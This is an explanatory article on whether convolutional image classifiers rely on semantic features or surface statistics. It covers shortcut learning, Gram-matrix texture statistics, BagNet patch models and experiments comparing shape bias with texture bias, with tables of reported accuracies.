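# Whether convolutional networks learn semantic or statistical representations of images

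## What would count as semantic rather than statistical learning in an image network?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image, layer after layer. Engineers used CNNs in the 1990s to read cheques and handwriting. CNNs became the dominant method in computer vision after 2012, when one almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods on ImageNet, a collection of about a million web photographs in 1,000 classes.

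A CNN that labels cats correctly in new photographs may have learned what makes something a cat, or only patterns that tend to accompany the label "cat", such as sofa cushions. Good test scores are compatible with either.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights covering, say, three by three pixels. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and, in most modern designs, replaces any negative result with zero. The resulting grid, a feature map, shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. Each layer has many filters, and its feature maps are the input to the next layer. Pooling layers between some of these layers typically keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the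 output insensitive to small shifts and distortions (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015).

Each entry in a feature map is the output of one unit, and the region of the input image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. If the units of one layer have receptive fields *r* pixels wide and neighbouring units sit *s* pixels apart, then a filter of width *k* in the next layer has a receptive field of *r* + (*k* − 1)*s* pixels. Two layers of three-by-three filters therefore cover five by five pixels. Pooling usually increases *s*, so the fields grow quickly with depth, and in large networks the last units can depend on hundreds of pixels in each direction. A receptive field that large allows a unit to respond to the outline of a whole animal but doesn't guarantee that it will.

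The final layers combine the earlier layers' outputs into one score per class. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, a photograph of a Samoyed (a white, wolf-like dog) scores 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf". Networks commonly end by applying the softmax function, which turns such scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

A convolutional network learns its filters during training, starting from random weights. It processes labelled images, and an objective function measures how far its scores are from the correct ones. An algorithm then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process. AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had 60 million adjustable parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled images. After training, researchers measure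 a network's accuracy on a separate test set of images.

### Labelling every pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel in an image a class label, such as road, person or sky, whereas classification gives one label to the whole image. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) showed how to convert a classifier into a segmentation network. They rewrote its final layers as filters, so that the network produces a coarse grid of class scores instead of a single set, and then enlarged the grid to the size of the image. The training error is a sum over pixels.

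The standard measure of success is intersection over union (IoU): the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. For class *i*,

$$\text{IoU}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of pixels of class *j* that the network labels as class *i*, and $t_i$ is the true number of pixels of class *i*. Suppose a cow covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels 900 pixels "cow", 800 of them correctly. The IoU is 800 / (1,000 + 900 − 800), or about 0.73. The mean over classes, mIoU, is a harsher test than counting correct pixels. In PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes plus background, about three quarters of the pixels are background. A network that labelled everything "background" would get roughly 75% of pixels right and an mIoU below 0.04.

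In semantic segmentation, "semantic" describes the labels, which stand for kinds of things. A high mIoU doesn't establish how a network arrives at those labels, and neither does high classification accuracy.

### The cow and the grass

All training does is lower a network's average error on a collection of labelled images. Every trained network, including any semantic one, has therefore learned from statistics. The distinction between semantic and statistical learning depends on whether the network uses regularities that define the class or ones that only accompany it.

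Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, and no photograph without a cow contains grass. A rule that detects cows and a rule that detects grass would then both fit the data perfectly.

| Image | Rule "label the animal" | Rule "label the grass" | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | cow | cow | yes |
| Cat on a sofa | not cow | not cow | yes |
| Cow on a beach | cow | not cow | no |
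| Empty meadow | not cow | cow | no |

Both rules have zero training error, so nothing in the training signal favours the animal rule. If the test images come from the same source, both rules also have zero test error, and a million more photographs of the same kind would not change that. Only the last two rows distinguish the rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for a rule that, like the grass rule, works on the training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change.

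Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. The network was not a CNN, whose use of the same filters at every position would have blocked this shortcut. Nothing in the images marks shape as the right answer, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of the intended rule depends on the observer.

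Real image collections include some exceptions, such as cows on beaches, but the evidence suggests that these may not be enough to determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same CNN, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only twice as large as on the ordinary images. The experiment shows that networks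 with nearly identical test scores can still differ in how well they classify other kinds of images, though it does not reveal which rules they learned.

### Which regularities define a class?

A semantic representation here means an internal state that changes with the properties that make something a member of its class and stays the same when other properties change. LeCun and colleagues illustrate both requirements with Samoyed dogs. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places can differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on the same background can look nearly alike. A good representation has to ignore differences in pose and background while preserving the difference between the dog and the wolf.

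Surface statistics are regularities of pixels, frequencies or local patterns that go with a label in the training images, whether or not they define the class. Some of them are also semantic features. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) separates core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious ones, which tend to occur with it but are not part of it, like the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. Crowd workers judged 1,160 pairs of an ImageNet class and a network unit that contributed strongly to predicting it, and called 160 of the pairs spurious, spread over 93 of the 232 classes. By this definition fur can be a core feature, and *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives otter fur as its example. A network that recognises otters by their fur is using a local statistical pattern that is also part of the otter.

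A network that uses texture may still have learned something about the class. Fur is part of an otter, but it isn't enough to define one, since an otter-skin rug has it too. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a proper definition of a spurious feature as difficult and uses a practical criterion instead. It counts a spurious feature as harmful if the feature triggers the class on its own, as when a network labels a bird feeder with no bird near it "hummingbird".

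### Shape, texture and two hypotheses

A cue is a kind of information in an image, such as shape, texture, colour or context, that can support a decision. Most of the dispute about CNNs concerns shape and texture. Texture is a pattern whose statistics are roughly the same everywhere within a region, such as fur or gravel. Global shape is the overall outline and arrangement of an object, and local shape is the contour and form of its parts.

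Researchers draw the line between shape and texture in different places. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the silhouette. It defines texture broadly enough to include many bottles side by side, although a single bottle has a shape. *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang and Mazurowski, 2023) criticizes earlier work for often using these words without a precise meaning. It restricts shape to the spatial relationship between the boundaries that separate an object from what lies outside it, and calls the arrangement of differently textured parts within the object "structure". Shuffling the windows and doors in a picture of a car without touching the outline would therefore change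 the car's shape under the first definition but not under the second. Experiments that use different definitions can reach opposite conclusions about whether CNNs "use shape" and both be right.

The traditional view is that CNNs build objects out of parts. LeCun and colleagues describe a first layer that detects edges, a second that detects arrangements of edges, a third that may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that detect objects as combinations of parts. Kriegeskorte (2015), in a review for vision scientists, wrote that a network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". People often quote that sentence without its qualifications. Kriegeskorte's "shape" included features defined by brightness and colour at any level of complexity, so it covered far more than outlines. He also warned that the units in the published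 pictures had been selected because they were easy to interpret, and might be exceptions.

The rival view is that CNNs mostly pool evidence from many small patches of fur, feather or metal, and that how the patches fit together matters little. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues named the two positions the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis, and tested them with pictures that combined, for instance, the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. In its pure form, the pooling view implies that a CNN doesn't use global shape. It could still use local shape, because a small patch can contain an eye or the rim of a wheel.

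### Behaviour, decoding and use

If ordinary test accuracy cannot show which rule a network has learned, the most direct approach is to alter one cue and record how the output changes. Putting two cues in conflict shows which one the network prefers, while removing a cue shows how much its performance relies on that cue. Preference and reliance can differ, since a network may follow texture whenever texture and shape conflict and still do well when only shape is left.

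Shelhamer and colleagues applied the second kind of test to segmentation. With intact images, their network scored an mIoU of 84.8 out of 100 on the object classes. Blacking out the background lowered this only to 81.0, while blacking out the objects lowered it to 19.8, so the network relied mainly on the objects' own pixels. They then trained a new network on images with the objects blacked out, and it scored 37.8. That score reflects shape as well as context, because blacking out a cow leaves a cow-shaped hole, and a network trained only on silhouettes scored 29.1. The gap between 19.8 and 37.8 shows a weakness in all such tests, since part of the first network's drop came from being tested on images unlike those it was trained on, rather than from the loss of information.

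Researchers can also examine the activity inside the network, usually with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some property, such as "there is grass", from a layer's activity. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but the network may not have learned it in training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compared trained CNNs with untrained ones and found that probes could recover shape and texture to some extent even from networks with random weights. Training made the property that the task required easier to decode and made irrelevant properties harder to decode, without always erasing them. Only the change from the untrained baseline can therefore count as learned. The choice of probe also matters. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use.

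Even a well-run probe shows only that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its output changes.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probing and intervention on a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer is a newer design that cuts an image into patches and lets information pass between them. They ran the network on an image with two objects and on a copy with one object removed, then transplanted the activity at the remaining object's patch from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this could change the answer from one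 to two, although probes recovered the count only poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting them had no effect. The result shows that a network may not use information that probes can decode, and may use information that they decode poorly. However, this is one network on an artificial task, and it is not a CNN, so the result doesn't show how often this mismatch occurs in ordinary image classifiers. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, track how much each hidden unit in image classifiers contributes to the output, and argue that this reveals causal processes that the units' activity alone does not.

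A convincing case that a network has learned a semantic representation of cows would need three findings. The network would have to label cows on beaches correctly and not label empty meadows "cow". Some internal state would have to track the presence of a cow across backgrounds, poses and lighting, more closely than in an untrained network. Copying that state from a run on a picture of a cow into a run on a picture without one would also have to make the network more likely to answer "cow".

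## Can images be classified from small patches without their arrangement?

If CNNs mostly pool evidence from small patches, a classifier should be able to discard the arrangement of an image's parts and still name the object. Matthias Bethge's group at the University of Tübingen tested this by summarising a trained network's activity without recording where in the image it occurred, and by building a network that never combines distant parts of an image.

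### A description of texture without positions

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to generate new samples of a texture, such as more gravel from a photograph of gravel. They ran the photograph through VGG-19, a CNN trained to recognise objects, and measured how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responded in the same places. For filters *i* and *j* in layer *l*, the measure is

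$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$$

where $F^l_{ik}$ is the response of filter *i* at position *k*, and the sum runs over every position in the feature map. The values for all pairs of filters form the Gram matrix of the layer.

Suppose one filter's responses at three positions are 2, 0 and 1, and another's are 3, 1 and 0. Their entry in the matrix is 2×3 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 6. Swapping the first and last positions for both filters gives 1×0 + 0×1 + 2×3, which is also 6. Rearranging the positions only reorders the terms of the sum, so the matrix records which filters respond together and how strongly, but not where.

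Gatys and colleagues made new textures by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of the original. For many natural textures, the result was almost indistinguishable from the source. When they applied the method to an ordinary photograph, it kept local detail but lost the overall arrangement. Matching more layers preserved larger regions.

They then computed Gram matrices for the ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the entries, to name the object. With the matrix from the last pooling layer, its top-5 accuracy was 87.7%, against 88.6% for the full network. (Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five with the highest scores.)

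This supports the pooling view, but not conclusively. Although the Gram matrix discards the position of each response, the response itself may already depend on how parts fit together. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a receptive field of 212 pixels for VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19. The same formula gives 268 pixels for the last pooling layer of VGG-19, more than the 224-pixel width of the images. A unit in that layer could in principle respond to a whole dog, with its head at one end and its tail at the other, and the Gram matrix would retain that response. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) shows that the area with real influence on a unit fills only a fraction of its theoretical receptive field, which makes whole-dog units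 less likely but does not rule them out.

The Gram matrix also does not correspond closely to what people mean by texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used Gram matrices from 12 CNNs to group 5,640 texture images, which people had sorted into 47 categories such as "striped" and "woven". The groups carried at most about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the human categories. The grouping method used no labels, so a trained classifier might recover more.

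### How BagNet works

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, closed the loophole by shrinking the receptive field itself. Their model, BagNet, revives an older idea. Before deep learning, the best image classifiers counted how often each of a set of local patterns occurred in an image, much as one might classify a document by its word counts while ignoring word order. These "bag-of-features" methods reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. BagNet learns its local patterns from the labelled images, and classifies an image in four steps:

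1. A modified ResNet-50 converts each small square patch into 2,048 numbers. The final units of a standard ResNet-50 have receptive fields of 483 pixels. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which do not widen the field, and so capped it at 9, 17 or 33 pixels.
2. A linear classifier, the same for every patch, turns the 2,048 numbers into a score for each of the 1,000 classes.
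3. For each class, the network averages the scores of all the patches.
4. The softmax function turns the averages into probabilities.

The average is the only step that brings distant patches together, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Brendel and Bethge reported that their BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. Geirhos and colleagues' study of texture bias gives slightly lower figures for the BagNets, alongside those for a standard ResNet-50. The table also includes top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class. The BagNets' top-1 figures come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025).

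| Network | Share of the image in one patch | Top-5 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% | 76.1% |

Patches that each cover about a fiftieth of the image are therefore enough to classify most of the benchmark's images correctly. However, the 33-pixel BagNet leaves the right class out of its top five predictions nearly twice as often as the ResNet-50 does (13.6% of images against 7.1%).

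### Fingers, beaks and bicycle wheels

Because every patch has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could look up which patches gave the most evidence for a class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these were often patches of fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold up the fish. Text was the main evidence for book jackets, so T-shirts with writing also scored highly for that class. The evidence for flamingos came from their beaks, and the evidence for grooms came from the place where the suit meets the neck. In one image, the edges of green cucumber pieces led the network to label a cleaver "Granny Smith".

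BagNet's averaging also has a consequence that can serve as a test for other networks. Let $\ell(x)$ be the score of some class for image *x*, before the softmax, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change to one region, such as painting over a wheel. For a BagNet with patches *q* pixels wide,

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

provided that the changes lie more than *q* pixels apart. The left side is the drop in score when all the changes happen together, and the right side adds up the drops from making them one at a time. The two are equal because no patch is large enough to include parts of two changes. Each patch's score therefore responds to one change at most, and the average simply adds up the effects.

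Brendel and Bethge illustrate this with an image of only five unconnected wheels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each wheel adds 3 points to the score for "bicycle", the frame adds 2 and the saddle adds 1. A BagNet would then give a complete bicycle 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 points and the five loose wheels 15.

### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNets?

Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on images "texturised" with the method of Gatys and colleagues. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. Brendel and Bethge concluded that VGG-16 relies on statistics of local features rather than global shape.

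The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The method makes texturised images by matching a network's own filter responses, and the linear classifier had already shown that such statistics carry nearly all the information VGG-19 needs, so networks had an advantage that people lacked. The scrambled pieces may also be large, because Gatys and colleagues matched layers up to the fourth pooling layer of VGG-19, where the receptive field works out to 124 pixels, more than half the width of the image. A network could therefore do well on such images while using the arrangement of features across areas far larger than a 33-pixel patch.

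The additivity equation provides a test that doesn't depend on texturising. Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid of squares and masked every second square in every second row by replacing it with its average colour. They compared the effect of masking all these squares at once with the sum of the effects of masking them one at a time. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

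Those interactions are evidence against a plain average, but they don't show that deeper networks use arrangement. A network that counted wheels and required exactly two would not satisfy the equation, even though it ignored where the wheels were. A network could also add up its evidence and still use position, for example by giving a wheel more weight at the bottom of the image than at the top.

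BagNets and ordinary networks depend on many of the same parts of an image. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, that contributed most to a 33-pixel BagNet's decision, the average probability that a standard ResNet-50 gave to its leading class fell to 0.29. Masking squares chosen by the best of four methods with full access to the ResNet-50 lowered that probability only to 0.38. But this doesn't show how the ResNet-50 uses those parts. A network that checked whether a beak was in the right position relative to an eye would also do worse if the beak were masked.

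Texturising fails with ResNets. Brendel and Bethge suggested that ResNets' stronger interactions might explain this, which would make the failure a hint that ResNets use larger structures. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) instead traced the problem to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The paper studied style transfer, which uses Gram matrices to repaint one picture in the style of another. Residual connections allow a few responses to grow very large from layer to layer, until they dominate the Gram matrix and the method copies only a few patterns. Removing the connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights greatly improved its results, and adding them to a VGG-like network ruined that network's results. A network with random weights has learned nothing about objects, so the failure is poor evidence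 about what trained ResNets use.

### Sufficient evidence and used evidence

Brendel and Bethge cautiously claim that many ImageNet networks follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part". They also make the bolder claim that deep networks improved on older methods mostly through better fine-tuning, rather than through a qualitatively different strategy. BagNet's accuracy alone can't support the bolder claim, which is about what standard networks use, because it shows only that local patches are sufficient to classify most of ImageNet.

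In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) tested whether CNNs learn to use arrangement when they can. They trained a network with a small receptive field, froze its weights, and used its output to train a second network that could combine features from across the image. If arrangement were useless, the second network should add little, and scrambling the positions of the features should make no difference.

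On ImageNet, the second network raised accuracy by a relatively small amount, and the gain disappeared when Farahat and colleagues scrambled the positions before training it. The gain was large on hand-drawn sketches, which have no surface texture. BagNets likewise lose much more accuracy than a ResNet-50 when both train on images with their original textures replaced, so patches suffice partly because of the kind of images in ImageNet.

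How much arrangement matters also varies between ImageNet classes. Farahat and colleagues took a second network, trained on unscrambled features from 11-pixel patches, and scrambled the features at test time. They measured F1, a score that penalises both missed and false detections. Some classes kept 91% of their F1 score and others only 5%. Zebras and brain corals were among the least affected classes, and water towers and horse carts were among the most affected. But Farahat and colleagues found no sign that their networks captured global shape. On the sketches, widening the first network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels brought little improvement. The networks seem to have used arrangement only to build medium-sized parts.

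These were purpose-built networks trained in two stages. Doshi and colleagues tested standard networks, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it labels both pictures correctly, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. A network that only pools small patches can't do this, except perhaps by using patches that straddle the joins between pieces. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so those patches evidently helped little.

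A standard ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in only 16.7% of pairs. It still scored well above the BagNets, which suggests that it uses some arrangement they cannot detect. Some of its failures may be due to the pictures being computer-generated paintings rather than photographs. But its internal activity also suggests that it makes limited use of arrangement. At every layer, two pictures of different animals made from the same pieces produced more similar activity than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces.

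A network with good ImageNet accuracy can score well on this test. A vision transformer trained on class labels had a top-1 accuracy of 76% and recognised 23.6% of the pairs. SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, had a top-1 accuracy of 75% and recognised 77.8%.

A CNN that relies on small patches may be using local shape, such as the shape of a flamingo's beak, rather than texture. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concludes that CNNs can encode local shape, including short edge segments and the relations between them, but are not sensitive to how these fit together as a whole. The boundary between texture and shape is partly a matter of scale. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," Kriegeskorte says in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*.

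The size of a patch also doesn't determine whether its evidence is semantic. A BagNet adds up evidence from a flamingo's beak and from an angler's fingers in photographs of tench in the same way, although only the beak is part of the animal named by the label.

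## Do trained networks rely on texture more than on shape?

A network could recognize a cat in an ordinary photograph by the texture of its fur or the shape of its outline, so accuracy on such photographs doesn't show which one the network uses. To separate the two, researchers have made pictures in which shape and texture conflict and pictures that lack one or the other. Their results have differed. Geirhos and colleagues titled their 2018 paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, while Burgert, Stoll and colleagues titled their 2025 paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

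### The shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues first collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of pure texture, such as elephant skin. They showed these to people and ran them through four CNNs trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Both people and networks recognised almost all the objects, even in greyscale, and almost all the textures. Black silhouettes of the same objects were much harder for the networks than for people, and line drawings of their edges were harder still.

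These results fit the texture hypothesis, but the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture. The networks had trained on photographs, which look very different from silhouettes and line drawings.

The main experiment used pictures that look more like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made them with style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until a CNN's responses at each position match its responses to the object picture, and the Gram matrices match those of the texture picture. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, 80 for each category, all from source pictures that the four networks had classified correctly.

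Observers saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then saw a noise pattern that limits further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. In the instructions, Geirhos and colleagues did not mention shape or texture, and they told observers that there was no right or wrong answer. The study had 97 observers across its nine experiments. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

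Their measure, shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape's category and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture's. Answers that match neither do not count. If a network labels 200 of 1,000 images by shape, 600 by texture and 200 as something else, its shape bias is 200 / 800, or 25%.

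| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

The averages hide large differences between categories. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which applies the same test to newer kinds of model, also found that the balance between shape and texture varied greatly between objects. The formula also leaves out failures to recognise an image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

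### Training on repainted photographs

Small patches are enough to classify most of ImageNet, so a network trained on it may not need anything larger. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph takes on the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline and the layout of its parts, but its fur turns into brush strokes that carry no information about the class. Geirhos and colleagues used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so a network trained on the new collection could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the quirks of one method.

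BagNets, which pool evidence from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged, provided a check on whether the repainting had worked. If brush strokes replace the informative textures, BagNets should do badly on the repainted images even after training on them.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, trained and tested on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy, trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
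| Standard ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Accuracy falls more with smaller patches, so the repainting does remove most of what very small patches offer. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that it forces a network to combine information over long distances, but the table supports a weaker claim. With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet still gets almost half of the images right, and a network could improve on that by using pieces 60 or 100 pixels wide, without relating an animal's head to its tail.

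A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary photographs. It reached a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs, although it had never trained on any. The network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on the repainted ones. The same architecture can therefore learn to prefer either texture or shape, depending on its training images. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was also more robust than the other to most of the image distortions that Geirhos and colleagues tested.

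### Rearranged silhouettes and jagged edges

Baker, Lu and colleagues, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, distinguished local from global shape. Their first experiment resembles cue conflict, except that the texture stays inside the object and the background is plain. They filled 40 silhouettes, half animals and half artefacts, with the surfaces of other objects and ran the pictures through VGG-19. People in a pilot study named the shapes easily.

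VGG-19's top answer matched the shape in five of the 40 pictures, the texture in four, and neither in the other 31. For example, it labelled an aeroplane covered in otter fur "hatchet". Baker and colleagues then compared only the probabilities of the shape and texture labels. The texture label was more probable for 23 pictures and the shape label for 17. Shape was favoured for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only 3 of the 20 animals. They suggest this is because artefacts tend to have distinctive parts, such as the claw of a hammer, whereas many animals have similar parts and change their outline with every pose.

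Other test pictures had no texture borrowed from another object. VGG-19's top five answers included the correct label for 2 of 20 glass figurines, 2 of 40 outline drawings and 20 of 40 black silhouettes. The black silhouettes differ only in their contours, so the network must have used some information about shape. But the number fell from 20 to 7 when the same silhouettes were white on black, and to 9 when they were red on white, although the colour does not change what the object is.

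The errors suggested that this shape information was local. For a simplified silhouette of a bear, drawn with mostly straight edges, the leading answers included "warplane" and "stretcher". These objects have straight edges and short curves but not the overall form of a bear.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea with six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they moved the parts around, which destroyed the outline but preserved most of the local contours. In the other, they left the parts in place and gave the outline a sawtooth edge.

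| Version of the silhouettes | VGG-19, right label among its top five | People, after a one-second view |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% correct |
| Outline with jagged edge | 0 of 6 | 92% correct |

The contrast is large, but the experiment used one network and six pictures. The comparison also favours the network on the rearranged pictures, because VGG-19 had five guesses from a fixed list of labels, while people had to write down a name. One participant described the rearranged violin as pieces of a broken guitar, which is reasonable because the picture no longer shows a violin.

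On average, the probability of the right label was more than twice as high for the intact silhouettes as for the rearranged ones, so the rearrangement did have an effect. The sawtooth edge may have added a misleading cue while removing a useful one, since VGG-19's answers included poodles and other curly-haired dogs. These results are better evidence that local contours outweigh global shape in VGG-19 than that global shape has no influence, although Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have "no access to global object shapes".

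### Preference without reliance

A network can prefer a cue without relying on it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that texture adds 5 points to the score of its class, shape adds 4, and 3 points are enough to beat any class that neither cue supports. When the two cues conflict, the network always classifies by texture, so its shape bias is zero. If the texture is removed, shape still adds 4 points, so the network still classifies the image correctly.

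Burgert and colleagues base their criticism mainly on the distinction between preference and reliance. They also object to how Geirhos and colleagues made and used the images. Style transfer copies colours and fragments of contour along with the texture. It also spreads the texture across both the object and the background, so a network that adds up local evidence gets more evidence for the texture's class. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

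Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on a version of the cue-conflict images in which the texture covers only the object, not the background. The networks' shape bias rose consistently, by about as much as training on stylised images had raised it. The networks themselves had not changed, so the measured bias partly reflects how much of the picture the texture covers. However, masking the background may also make the outline easier to detect, which would strengthen the shape cue as well as weaken the texture cue.

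### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened a single cue in each photograph and recorded how much accuracy survived. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories, 20 human participants and 12 networks. Participants chose from written names instead of icons. There were four alterations:

- For global shape, they cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles, each about 75 pixels wide.
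- For local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while leaving strong edges in place.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. "Older training" means a basic procedure with little variation in the training images, and "modern training" means a longer one in which the training images are artificially altered in many ways. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, while EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are CNNs designed to need little computation. CLIP is a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions.

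| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
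| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

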